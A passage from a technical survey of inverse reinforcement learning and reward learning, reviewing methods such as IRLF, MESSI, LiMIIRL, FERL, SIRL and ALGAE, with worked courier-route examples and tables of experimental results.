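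Much of this advantage may be speed, because both kinds of demonstration seem to have come from the same five starting states. But IRLF still did better when the researchers drew successes from up to 2,000 starting states and failures from only five. It also did better on a simulated factory task with five features.

Their last test used 47 real trajectories in which an expert steered a telepresence robot towards a person while politely avoiding somebody else. For safety, they collected the 59 failures in a simulator, where the driver ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers ran ordinary IRL on each set, treated the two results as true rewards, and generated new demonstrations from them. IRLF recovered the "successful" reward better than ordinary IRL did. The researchers never ran a learned policy on a robot. They also could not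 tell from this test whether the failures differed from the successes partly because they came from a simulator, because any such difference would already be part of the rewards they treated as true.

The second update sets w_F outright instead of adjusting it gradually, which can make training unstable. IRLF therefore starts with a large λ, so that the failures have almost no effect at first, and reduces λ each round. Without this schedule, performance on the robot data oscillated before it settled.

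### Skilled and less skilled players

As a label for demonstrations, skill is less closely tied to the task than failure is. For example, in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) used motion capture to record matches between skilled and naive players, to find out which information guides an expert's choice of where and how to return the ball. Their features describe the positions of the players and the ball but leave out spin and the habits of particular opponents.

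Abbeel and Ng's algorithm requires computing the best policy for each trial reward, which the researchers could not do because a human opponent is hard to simulate. They instead searched a finite set of policies, each taken from one player's recordings, with the less skilled players supplying the alternatives.

Muelling and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the weights. One applies Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to the average features of whole rallies, and another is relative entropy IRL. The third compares players in similar situations, because players rarely plan more than a few strokes ahead and the start of a rally says little about its end. For every state the expert faced, it finds the most similar states in the other players' recordings and compares the feature totals that followed. If d is the sum of these differences, the method chooses the weights that maximise

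w · d − λ‖w‖²

The solution is w = d/(2λ), so each feature's weight is proportional to how much more of that feature the expert's play produced in similar situations.

The learned reward was enough to distinguish the expert from players with other skill levels and playing styles. The features therefore appear to separate the players, but a reward can do that without describing what the expert wants. Muelling and colleagues assume that the expert's actions are preferable because they help to win the game, but the expert may also play differently because a stronger or faster player can make shots that others can't.

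Suppose two players care only about winning the point. Each can aim for the edge of the table or its centre. A ball that lands near the edge wins the point 80% of the time, and one that lands in the centre wins 50%.

| Player | Aim | Chance of landing | Chance of winning the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Edge | 90% | 72% |
| Expert | Centre | 95% | 47.5% |
| Novice | Edge | 40% | 32% |
| Novice | Centre | 85% | 42.5% |

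The expert aims for the edge and the novice for the centre. A method that contrasts them will put a positive weight on aiming for the edge, even though both players want the same thing. If a robot with the novice's accuracy follows the learned reward, it will win 32% of its points instead of 42.5%.

Comparing the players in similar situations doesn't solve this, because they would still differ in accuracy. Comparing one player's won and lost rallies would hold accuracy roughly constant, though luck and the opponent's play would still vary. If each player's accuracy were known, a learner could also model the players as sharing one reward but having different transition probabilities. The difference in skill would then be useful, since Cao and colleagues' identification theorem relies on demonstrators who face different dynamics.

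### Labelled and unlabelled trajectories

Often only a few trajectories carry a label. A car company might have one drive by a trusted expert and thousands by strangers, some good and some bad. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both kinds, in work that dates from 2015. Their method, MESSI, fits the expert's trajectories with the maximum-entropy model and subtracts a penalty computed from all n trajectories, labelled or not:

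(λ/2n) Σ s(τ, τ′) (w · (f(τ) − f(τ′)))²

The sum runs over all pairs of trajectories. The bracket on the right is the difference between their returns, and s measures how similar they are, for example by

s(τ, τ′) = exp(−‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The penalty discourages rewards that give very different returns to similar trajectories. It never asks whether an unlabelled trajectory is good.

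In the main experiment, a car drives on a four-lane highway. The four features record collisions, driving off the road, being in the two left lanes and being in the two right lanes. The true reward penalises collisions and leaving the road but does not depend on the lane. The learner is given one expert trajectory, which happens to stay on the left. The lane features are therefore spurious, but ordinary maximum-entropy IRL cannot distinguish the expert's lane choice from a preference.

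The learner also gets 20 unlabelled trajectories, by default half from the expert's true reward and half from a different one. Audiffren and colleagues found that MESSI then had fewer collisions and off-road incidents than the ordinary method, on average over 50 runs. It still did better as long as at least about 15% of the unlabelled trajectories came from the expert's reward. When none did, and they came instead from a reward that gave collisions less weight or none, MESSI did worse than the ordinary method, and its performance fell further with more data.

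The formula may explain this. The researchers scaled every feature total to lie between 0 and 1 and set σ to 5, so the similarity of two trajectories was always at least exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. Because all pairs count as fairly similar, the penalty mostly shrinks the weights on features that vary a lot among the recorded trajectories. Good drivers use both sides of the road and rarely crash, so with their data the penalty shrinks the weights on lanes but not the weight on collisions. Careless drivers vary in how often they crash, so with their data it shrinks the weight on collisions too.

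A hand-made similarity measure can help more. In a small grid with a pit in the middle, good paths turn exactly once, and the researchers defined similarity by the number of turns. MESSI's advantage was larger there, but the measure already included most of what the method needed to learn.

Audiffren and colleagues also tried guessing which unlabelled trajectories the expert might have produced and weighting them accordingly. This did worse than MESSI in all but a few iterations. The early reward was too inaccurate for judging the trajectories, and the errors grew as each guess affected the next reward.

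### Several goals in one set of recordings

Some recordings come from competent demonstrators who want different things, with no record of who wanted what. Pooling their demonstrations can hide a feature that matters to all of them. Suppose one courier wants a short walk and always takes B, while another wants a long walk and always takes C. Together they average 6 steps. If steps are the only feature, the best-fitting weight is zero, even though both couriers care about the length of the walk.

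The usual way to handle several kinds of behaviour is to fit a mixture of K rewards. Expectation maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory belongs to each reward and refitting the rewards using those probabilities. The result depends heavily on the starting point. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) chooses the starting point by clustering the trajectories according to their feature totals. It then either fits a reward to each cluster or, to save computation, uses the cluster's average feature totals as the reward's weights.

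They prove that the cheaper start is close to a solution of EM if the features separate the groups. In the simplest form of their condition, any two trajectories τ and τ′ from one group, and any trajectory τ″ from outside it, must satisfy

φ(τ) · (φ(τ′) − φ(τ″)) ≥ d

for some d above zero, where φ(τ) holds the feature totals of τ. In other words, if we use one trajectory's feature totals as reward weights, its whole group must outscore every other possible trajectory by at least d. Each group must also be compact compared with d. The full version lets a minority of trajectories in each group break these rules. The error bound has one part that depends on the share of atypical or misplaced trajectories and another that shrinks exponentially as d grows. It concerns only how much the next round of EM would change the groups, so it doesn't guarantee that the groups are the right ones.

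The condition can fail even when the behaviours are easy to tell apart. Suppose one courier always takes route A and another always takes route B, and the features are steps and lawn cells. The researchers recommend first subtracting the average of the data, which is 5 steps and 1.5 lawn cells. This turns A into (1, −1.5), B into (−1, 1.5) and the unused route C into (3, −1.5). With A's new totals as weights, A scores 3.25 but C scores 5.25. The quick initialisation gives steps a positive weight, as if the first courier took the longer route because they liked walking. Fitting a reward to each cluster avoids this mistake, since the maximum-entropy model takes C into account.

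Snoswell and colleagues tested the method on grids with three kinds of terrain, where each agent prefers one kind. The table gives averages over 100 random grids with 100 demonstrations each. Grouping error is 0 if the groups are perfect. Reward error is the true value lost by optimising the learned rewards, when they are paired with the true ones in the way that minimises this loss. Misfit is the negative log-likelihood of new trajectories. Lower is better in every column.

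| Start | Rounds of EM | Misfit | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True groups given | not applicable | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Clustering did about as well as using the true groups. A random start fitted new trajectories almost as well but had nearly twice the reward error, so a good fit is weak evidence that the learner has found the right goals.

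The researchers then gradually broke the separation condition by adding wind, which blows agents onto terrain they don't want. Feature totals from different groups began to overlap, and every method got worse on every measure. Clustering generally still did better than a random start.

The condition also failed badly on GPS records from taxis in Porto, where the features were road type, number of lanes and region of the city. Starting from fitted rewards cut the average training time from 198 minutes to 68, while the start that needed less computation took 243. All three versions fitted new trips about equally well. One learned reward, which favoured higher speed limits, covered 85% to 90% of drivers. No one knows the drivers' real goals, so the faster training can't show whether these groups exist, and the method might only have reached an equally arbitrary grouping sooner.

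### Features learned from earlier tasks

Clustering relies on features that someone has already chosen. Known tasks with different goals can instead supply the features. In Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, an agent first practises many tasks in one environment by ordinary reinforcement learning, with known rewards and no demonstrations. The method, BASIS, trains a neural network φ that all the tasks share, along with a short weight vector wₖ for each task k, so that

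rₖ(s, a) ≈ wₖ · φ(s, a)

The network's features must distinguish high-reward steps from low-reward ones in every task. A second network, ψ, predicts each feature's discounted total following an action, which SCIRL estimates as μ(s, a). The action's value is then w · ψ(s, a).

When demonstrations of a new goal arrive, BASIS keeps φ fixed and starts with the average of the old weight vectors. It then adjusts the weights and ψ to make the demonstrated actions more probable, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. Most of the feature learning is already done, so the learner mainly has to find a few weights.

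In one test, the agent practised picking one kind of fruit per task. The new demonstrator picked 80% red fruit and 20% orange, a mixture that never appeared in the practice tasks. After 100 demonstrations, BASIS predicted the true reward more accurately than the other methods did after 1,000. On a simulated highway, BASIS needed only one demonstration to beat them. The paper's claim to infer rewards from fewer than 100 trajectories is based on this measure of accuracy.

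The behaviour was less impressive. In the fruit task, the BASIS policy still earned 15 less than the expert's 40 after 10,000 demonstrations, though the other methods did worse. Comparing methods on reward prediction also gives BASIS an advantage, because it learns the scale of rewards from practice with known ones, and scale doesn't affect the best policy. Behaviour is therefore the better comparison, and Abdulhai and colleagues report that, by that measure, BASIS beat the best alternative with about a third of the demonstrations. Removing either the practice or ψ made results worse in all three test environments.

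The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that somebody has to design practice tasks relevant to the new goal. If no task rewards or penalises crossing a lawn, nothing in the training pushes φ to record lawns. The feature needed to explain a courier who avoids lawns would then be missing, and further demonstrations could not add it because φ stays fixed.

### Different people

People who share a goal can still differ in how they like to reach it. Ovinnikov and colleagues treated such differences as habits to filter out, but a robot that has to play in a particular person's style should learn them. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) keeps them by learning a shared task reward and a further reward for each strategy. In two simulated tasks and a real table tennis task, the method recovered the rewards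 and imitated the strategies better than those it was compared with.

Another design gives everyone the same features but different weights, so that person i has the reward wᵢ · φ. Barreto and colleagues take this approach in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), though they learn from people's comparisons between options rather than from demonstrations. Once the features are known, fitting a new person's reward requires learning only one weight per feature. But if that person cares about something that nobody in the original group had a preference about, the shared features may not measure it.

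## Features taught by people

A person may care about something that none of the robot's features measure. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, argue that the person should then teach the missing feature before demonstrating the task. Haug and colleagues' teacher lowered the teaching risk by adding features from a ready-made set. Bobu and colleagues' method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), instead builds a new feature from short movements that the person makes to teach it.

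### Why demonstrations teach features poorly

Suppose someone guides a robot arm around a laptop while it holds a cup of coffee. The person may want to protect the laptop, but the same movement would also fit a preference for keeping the cup upright or for curved paths. Deep IRL, which trains a neural network to score demonstrations above sampled trajectories, must learn both what matters and how much from the same data.

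Demonstrations also leave out most of the bad states. A person who wants to protect the laptop never holds the cup over it, just as the courier never crosses a lawn. But when teaching a feature, the person can put the arm in a state that a good demonstration would avoid.

People find it easier to compare how much of a feature two states have than to give its exact value. Bobu and colleagues reject the simplest way to teach a feature, which is to ask for its value in many states, because a network would need a very large number of these labels and people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on their preferences.

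### Feature traces

A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the feature's value never increases. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person can cover more of the space with a few more traces in other directions and from other heights.

FERL trains a neural network φ to give earlier states in a trace higher values than later ones. For any two states s and s′, the model's probability that s has the higher value is

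P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the formula that Tien and colleagues used for comparisons between trajectories, with a feature in place of the reward. The first part of the loss covers every pair in which s comes before s′ in the same trace:

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

If φ is 2 for the earlier state and 0 for the later one, P is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the values are swapped, the pair adds 2.13.

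Order within traces is not enough, because one trace could run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0. By default, FERL assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. The second part of the loss pairs each trace's start with the starts of the others, and each end with the other ends:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

Each term is smallest when the two values are equal and P is 0.5. The total loss is L_ord + λL_equiv. For features that have no steady path from highest to lowest, the person can give a trace's starting or ending value as a percentage of the feature's range.

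A trace of m states yields m(m − 1)/2 ordered pairs, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the main experiments, yields 465. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 endpoint pairs, 45 for the starts and 45 for the ends. To keep the ordered pairs from dominating, the researchers repeated the endpoint pairs and set λ to 10.

The 465 pairs contain no more information than the 30 comparisons between consecutive states, which determine all the others. A trace also does not record how fast the feature falls. A laptop penalty that fades gradually and one that drops sharply at 20 centimetres would produce the same order, although they imply different rewards. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find sharp limits cumbersome to teach in this way.

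Traces can be confounded too. The courier could teach the lawn feature by standing in the middle of a lawn and walking off it. In the old town, that walk leads from a sunny lawn to a shaded path, so the trace would fit "sunny" equally well. A second trace, from a shaded lawn to a sunny path, would rule out "sunny" because only the amount of lawn falls in both traces.

### From features to weights

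Once the person has taught the features, FERL treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. If the robot starts with no features, the person teaches each one in turn and then gives a few demonstrations. The maximum-entropy model learns the weights from these demonstrations.

In the other version, the robot already has some features and is carrying out a task when the person pushes its arm. The robot estimates the trajectory τ_H that the person wanted by spreading the effect of the push smoothly over the planned trajectory τ. If the weights w describe costs, the update is

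w ← w − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

Here Φ is the total of each feature along a trajectory, and α is the step size. If the push lowers the cup towards the table, the total height falls and the cost weight on height rises. FERL updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, because earlier work found that people find it easier to correct one thing at a time.

### Detecting a missing feature

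This update can do harm if the person was correcting something the robot has no feature for. Suppose the person twists the robot's hand to level a tilted cup, and the twist also lowers the hand slightly. A robot with a feature for height but none for tilt would learn to keep its hand low.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had developed a test for this situation. They add a number β to the maximum-entropy model:

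P(τ) ∝ exp(−β w · Φ(τ))

At β = 0 the person's behaviour is random with respect to the robot's features, and at large β the person almost always minimises the cost. The researchers fix the length of w at 1, because doubling w would otherwise have the same effect as doubling β, and infer β along with the weights. If β is low for every choice of weights, no reward based on the current features explains what the person did.

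Computing this for every possible set of weights is too slow while the robot is moving. For a push u, the researchers therefore find the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, and estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is now the cost of effort. Take a two-dimensional push, set λ to 1, and suppose that the robot measures only height. A push of 4 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 17. Pushing straight down by 4 would have had the same effect on height, with a squared size of 16, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 1) = 1. For a push of 1 unit down and 4 sideways, the difference is 17 − 1 = 16, and β̂ is about 0.06. Most of the second push did nothing that the robot can measure, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

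In FERL, the robot asks for a new feature if β̂ is below 0.1, a threshold that was chosen without much tuning. The person then gives traces, and the robot learns the feature from them, adds it with a weight of zero, and uses the original push to set the new weight.

Low confidence can come from clumsy demonstrations as well as from a missing feature. When Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from a laptop, ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, and including them lowered the most likely β from about 100 to about 1. Confidence can also be low because a feature is defined in an unnatural way. The robot's table feature added up the cup's height at every moment, so the ideal demonstration dropped the cup to the table at once and slid it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked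 like a mistake. Another cause could presumably be a preference that needs a compound of known features rather than a new measurement, such as the driver's preference for slowing down only near police cars.

The opposite error is also possible. In another test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that people meant to avoid it. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence, because other people had ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots have more features that could explain a movement.

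In a user study with 12 more people, estimating β clearly reduced the error when the correction concerned a missing feature, but made no significant difference when it concerned a known one. However, when that robot could not explain a push, it could only learn less from it, ignore it or stop. The FERL experiments tested the features and rewards learned after a request, but not how often the robot makes a request when it should.

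### How well people teach features

The FERL experiments used a Jaco arm, which has seven joints, and six features:

- the height of the hand above the table
- how far a coffee cup is from upright
- horizontal closeness to a laptop, within 30 centimetres
- the same, with the laptop in a new place at test time
- closeness to a person, which extends three times as far in front of them as to the side
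- being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them

Someone familiar with the algorithm gave traces on the real arm. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The other features generally needed more, and the last one had only roughly the right shape with ten traces.

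For most of these features, the state consisted of 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects. The orientation of the hand adds nine more, but training on all 36 made some features much worse because the network picked up spurious correlations. The main results therefore use either positions or orientation, depending on which the feature needs. The researchers also tried an automatic test for choosing between the two, which was right about 85% of the time. When they cut the input for the two-object feature to the nine numbers that define it, the network learned the fine detail it had missed. Teaching a feature by traces therefore still works better when someone first selects the right raw measurements.

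Twelve people unfamiliar with FERL then taught three of the features, with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. Their features had much lower errors than untrained networks. The errors were higher than those of expert-taught features. This difference wasn't significant, but the study was too small to establish that the two are equally good. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and they had watched a video, read a manual and practised on another feature. The researchers also told them which features to teach, whereas a person who pushes a robot's arm to correct it would first have to work out what the robot was missing.

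### Taught features against deep IRL

In the first comparison, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The true reward depended on the missing feature and only one of the known ones. FERL got up to ten traces and a correction. The deep IRL network got up to ten demonstrations, each about twice as long as a trace, and also received the known features as inputs. FERL's reward was closer to the true one with every amount of data, and it led to better trajectories. FERL improved steadily with more traces, while deep IRL showed no such trend with more demonstrations.

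FERL outperformed deep IRL even when novices taught it the missing feature in a simulator and deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert still supplied the corrections used to set the weights.

The second comparison started with no features. The true reward depended on the table alone, on the table and the laptop, or on those two and closeness to a person.

| | One feature | Two features | Three features |
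|---|---|---|---|
| FERL, most data | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations |
| Deep IRL, most data | 10 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |
| Resulting behaviour, expert teaching | about equal | FERL better | FERL better |

With features taught by novices, FERL had no significant advantage over deep IRL on these tasks. Each novice feature contains some error, so a reward built from several features combines their errors. Bobu and colleagues point out that deep IRL again had expert data from the real robot. They expect novices to teach better features by hand than with a mouse, but did not test this.

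Even with experts, the comparison favours FERL because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the expert taught. FERL therefore had the right features and the right form of reward from the start, whereas deep IRL had to find both. The deep IRL baseline was also simpler than guided cost learning, since it compared the demonstrations with only one planned trajectory for each start and goal and used no importance weights. The experiments are good evidence that a person who can identify the relevant features should teach them, but weaker evidence about people who can't. Bobu and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone would know how to give traces for something as abstract as comfort.

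### Asking which behaviours are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), in which the robot shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most alike. The person doesn't have to identify any feature. Two trajectories can look quite different and still be alike in everything the person cares about, such as staying low and away from a laptop.

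One such question could resolve the courier's confounding. Take route A from the old town and routes D and E from the second yard.

| Route | Steps | Lawn cells | Shaded cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

People can pair the routes without saying which one is best. Someone who thinks about lawns would pair A with D, someone who thinks about shade would pair A with E, and someone who thinks only about distance would pair D with E.

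SIRL trains a network φ that turns a whole trajectory into a short list of numbers. The distance between two trajectories is d(τ, τ′) = ‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖². If the person pairs τ₁ with τ₂ and leaves out τ₃, the loss is

max(d(τ₁, τ₂) − d(τ₁, τ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(τ₂, τ₁) − d(τ₂, τ₃) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when the chosen pair is closer together, by at least α, than either is to the third trajectory. Suppose the courier pairs A with D, and α is 1. If φ is the number of shaded cells divided by 4, its values for A, D and E are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. If φ is the number of lawn cells divided by 3, the values are 0, 0 and 1, and the loss is zero.

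After this training, the robot learns each person's reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, using φ as the features. Bobu and colleagues say the same features could support other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, but they tested only comparisons.

The simulations used a small grid and a Jaco arm, each with four true features. Each arm trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. The researchers froze each trained network and measured how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted the true features. With enough answers, SIRL did better than networks trained to reconstruct trajectories or to predict preferences. For the arm, rewards built on SIRL's features were no better than chance after 100 answers unless the network had first learned to reconstruct trajectories, but after 1,000 answers they were more accurate than those of every other method. An untrained random network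 often beat the networks trained on preferences, probably because those had learned features that merely correlated with the preferences in their data.

Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each about an arm moving near a table and a laptop. The network trained on their pooled answers had about half the error of a random network in predicting the two features, height and distance from the laptop. Rewards built on it also predicted people's preferences better, even for a person whose answers were left out of the training. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found that trajectories looked more or less alike depending on the viewing angle. Others struggled when both features changed, because they had to decide which counted for more.

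### What each answer reveals and costs

| | Feature trace | Similarity question |
|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Move the arm so that one feature falls | Pick the two most similar of three trajectories |
| What the answer reveals | The order of all states in the trace | Which pair is closest, taking all relevant features together |
| Must the person single out a feature? | Yes | No |
| What remains unclear | How fast the feature falls, and whether something else changed with it | Which feature made the pair similar |
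| Data in the user study | 10 traces per person for each of 3 features | 100 answers from each of 10 people for 2 features in total |

A trace of 31 states gives 465 comparisons, while a similarity answer gives two. But a similarity answer takes only a click, needs no physical access to the robot, and can help other users. FERL outputs a single number that a person has named, such as closeness to the laptop, which the designer can plot and check. SIRL's loss depends only on the distances between its outputs, which stay the same if all the outputs are rotated together, so no single output has to correspond to the table or the laptop.

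Neither user study shows whether FERL or SIRL makes better use of a person's time. FERL's participants taught features of states, while SIRL's judged whole trajectories, and SIRL's study compared the result only with a random network. In both studies, the researchers told participants in advance which features mattered. Similarity questions should have their main advantage when people can't list what they care about, but SIRL's study did not test that case.

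### Learning from choices people already make

People must answer tedious similarity questions before the robot does anything useful for them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead collect comparable data while people customise a robot for themselves. In their study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. Participants chose from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, browsing up to a hundred options at a time and trying out the ones that interested them.

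The method, CLEA, treats the options a person tried as one group and the ones they passed over as another. It draws two options from one group and one from the other, and trains the features with the same loss as SIRL. In a second study with 42 new people, CLEA's features captured more of what was relevant to users' preferences than features learned without human input, and finding those preferences took fewer questions.

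Users provide these labels without extra work, but the labels are less precise than deliberate answers. A person may pass over one sound because it is too loud and another because it is too quiet, and minimizing the loss then makes the features of these two opposite sounds more similar. Pooling many people's choices probably reduces this problem, since someone else may have tried one of the two sounds and not the other.

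### Choosing what to ask, and changing the scene

A robot can also have the right feature but too little evidence about its weight. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot uses the variance of each feature in the demonstrations to find features that the data probably leave unclear, then asks for more demonstrations about them. These requests improved the learned reward in simulations of a Jaco arm. The method assumes that a person who is asked about an irrelevant feature will repeat their original behaviour, but a real person might take the question as a hint that the feature should matter. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* asks for preferences instead of demonstrations and accepts learned features as candidates, so in principle a robot could combine it with features taught by traces.

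Better questions don't help if every available movement changes several things at once. Dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the objects instead. The person shifts the laptop out of the robot's way in a virtual scene, while the robot repeats the same motion. Its speed, path and posture stay constant, so they can't explain the change. In the courier example, the person would keep the route and the trees but replace the lawn with paving.

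The FERRET method learns from traces made by moving either the robot or an object. In one test, a cup that didn't matter stood next to the laptop. With traces made by moving the robot, all of the networks gave high values to the area around both objects, and none learned that the laptop was the one to avoid. With traces made by moving the laptop, one version of FERRET learned nearly the right feature. Two versions based on graph networks marked too wide an area, and FERL's original network couldn't connect the feature to the laptop.

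The successful version received the hand's distance from each object and the object's type as inputs, so the researchers had already supplied much of the feature. The graph versions had to compute spatial relations themselves. They did better on a different preference, which was to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. An edit can also leave some confounding, since moving the laptop away from the robot's path moves it away from the cup as well. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied which kind of correction other people would choose.

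## Features proposed by language models

To give a robot a feature trace, a person must first work out which feature is missing. A language model may be able to guess it, because the model was trained on huge amounts of text in which people tell each other to keep off the grass, hold cups upright and keep drinks away from laptops. The model can therefore supply a prior about which properties of a scene people tend to care about, which a few demonstrations can't. For example, every trip through the courier's old town could be explained by either a liking for shade or a dislike of crossing lawns, but most people would guess the dislike of crossing lawns.

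### One round of ALGAE

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built a method called ALGAE around this prior. A language model proposes features one at a time, and maximum-entropy IRL sets their weights:

1. Fit weights to the current features, and compute the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
2. Compare it with the demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough.
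3. Otherwise, give the language model both trajectories, a description of the task and scene, and the list of current features. Ask for the one new feature that best explains the difference.
4. Ask the model for code that computes this feature from the raw state.
5. Add the feature to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose the courier always takes route A and the learner starts with steps as its only feature. The best-fitting weight on steps is zero, so the three routes tie. Suppose the learner breaks the tie by picking B, the shortcut. The language model receives the cells visited on A and B and a map that labels lawns and trees. It might return "number of lawn cells crossed" and a short function that counts them. Refitting the weights penalizes both steps and lawn cells, which makes A the best route. The loop stops because the learner's route now matches the courier's.

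MMPBoost also compares a planned path with a demonstrated one, but it can build a feature from an accidental difference between them. A language model with a good prior is less likely to propose such a feature. Proposing one feature at a time also keeps the list short, which leaves fewer weights to fit from a few demonstrations.

### Results on grids and robots

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the language model. On 5-by-5 grids, an agent had to reach a goal and also avoid a stove, avoid lava, or visit water. Irrelevant objects, such as a ball, were nearby. In a second simulation, a Jaco arm carried a cup of coffee, and 97 numbers described each of the 21 states in a trajectory. The researchers tested each learned reward with a new goal and, separately, with the relevant object in a new place. The table gives the true reward in the test with the moved object, on a scale from 0 for the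 worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best.

| Relevant feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lava | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Water | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
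| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Rewards learned from the raw state were often no better than a random trajectory. A language model given only the task and scene did much better, but it tended to list many irrelevant features. Comparing the demonstration with a failed attempt narrowed the list.

For closeness to a person, ALGAE only tied with the model that also set the weights, and with a new goal it scored 0.66 against that model's 0.67, although Peng and colleagues write that it outperformed the alternatives on every feature. The results come from three runs, so its lead on the table feature is also uncertain.

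ALGAE was then tested on Spot, a legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each of three tasks. In one task, the robot had to water a plant from the height a person had demonstrated. ALGAE outperformed the language model that set the feature weights itself by more than it had in simulation. In the cluttered room, that model had included the robot's position relative to every object among its features.

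These tests made the task easier in two ways. Each left out only one relevant feature, except for a follow-up that left out two. In that follow-up, the reward improved with each round. The researchers also decided when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, which a real learner doesn't have. They suggest that a person could make this judgment instead, but they didn't test this.

### Features written from pictures

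*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) gives GPT-4o pictures of the demonstration instead of a list of numbers, along with a task description and the code that defines the robot's state. GPT-4o returns a Python function that computes a set of features. IRL fits the feature weights and trains a policy, and GPT-4o then revises the function using the feature totals of the policy and the demonstrations.

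This feedback can show that the policy fails to match a listed feature, but not which features are missing from the list. For example, step totals alone can't distinguish route A from a coin flip between B and C. ALGAE's model receives whole trajectories, so it could detect the difference.

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations each. They compared it with EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes the entire reward from a text description. ELEMENTAL did better on eight tasks, and its average improvement over all nine was 42.3%. That average uses the best of three runs and counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA produced no working code for it. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first attempts at code ran, compared with fewer than half of EUREKA's, so writing features seems easier for the model than writing a complete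 reward. ELEMENTAL took longer, at 168 minutes per task against EUREKA's 68.

On a task where a robot hand manipulates an object, the score was 22.97 with revision and 0.02 without it. The evidence for the pictures is more mixed. The cabinet-opening task succeeded only with the right pictures, but on another robot-hand task, the score was 2.33 with pictures of random behaviour, 2.71 with pictures of real demonstrations and 0.03 with no pictures.

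### Whole rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the whole reward as a Python program, without giving it a description of the task. The model receives states from expert trajectories and from negative ones, such as those of a random policy, and returns several programs meant to give the expert states higher rewards. GRACE scores each program with AIRL's classification objective. It then prompts the model to improve a program, providing some states that the program scored badly and the rewards it gave them. GRACE keeps the best programs for the next round. The code can combine conditions as freely as FIRL's conjunctions do.

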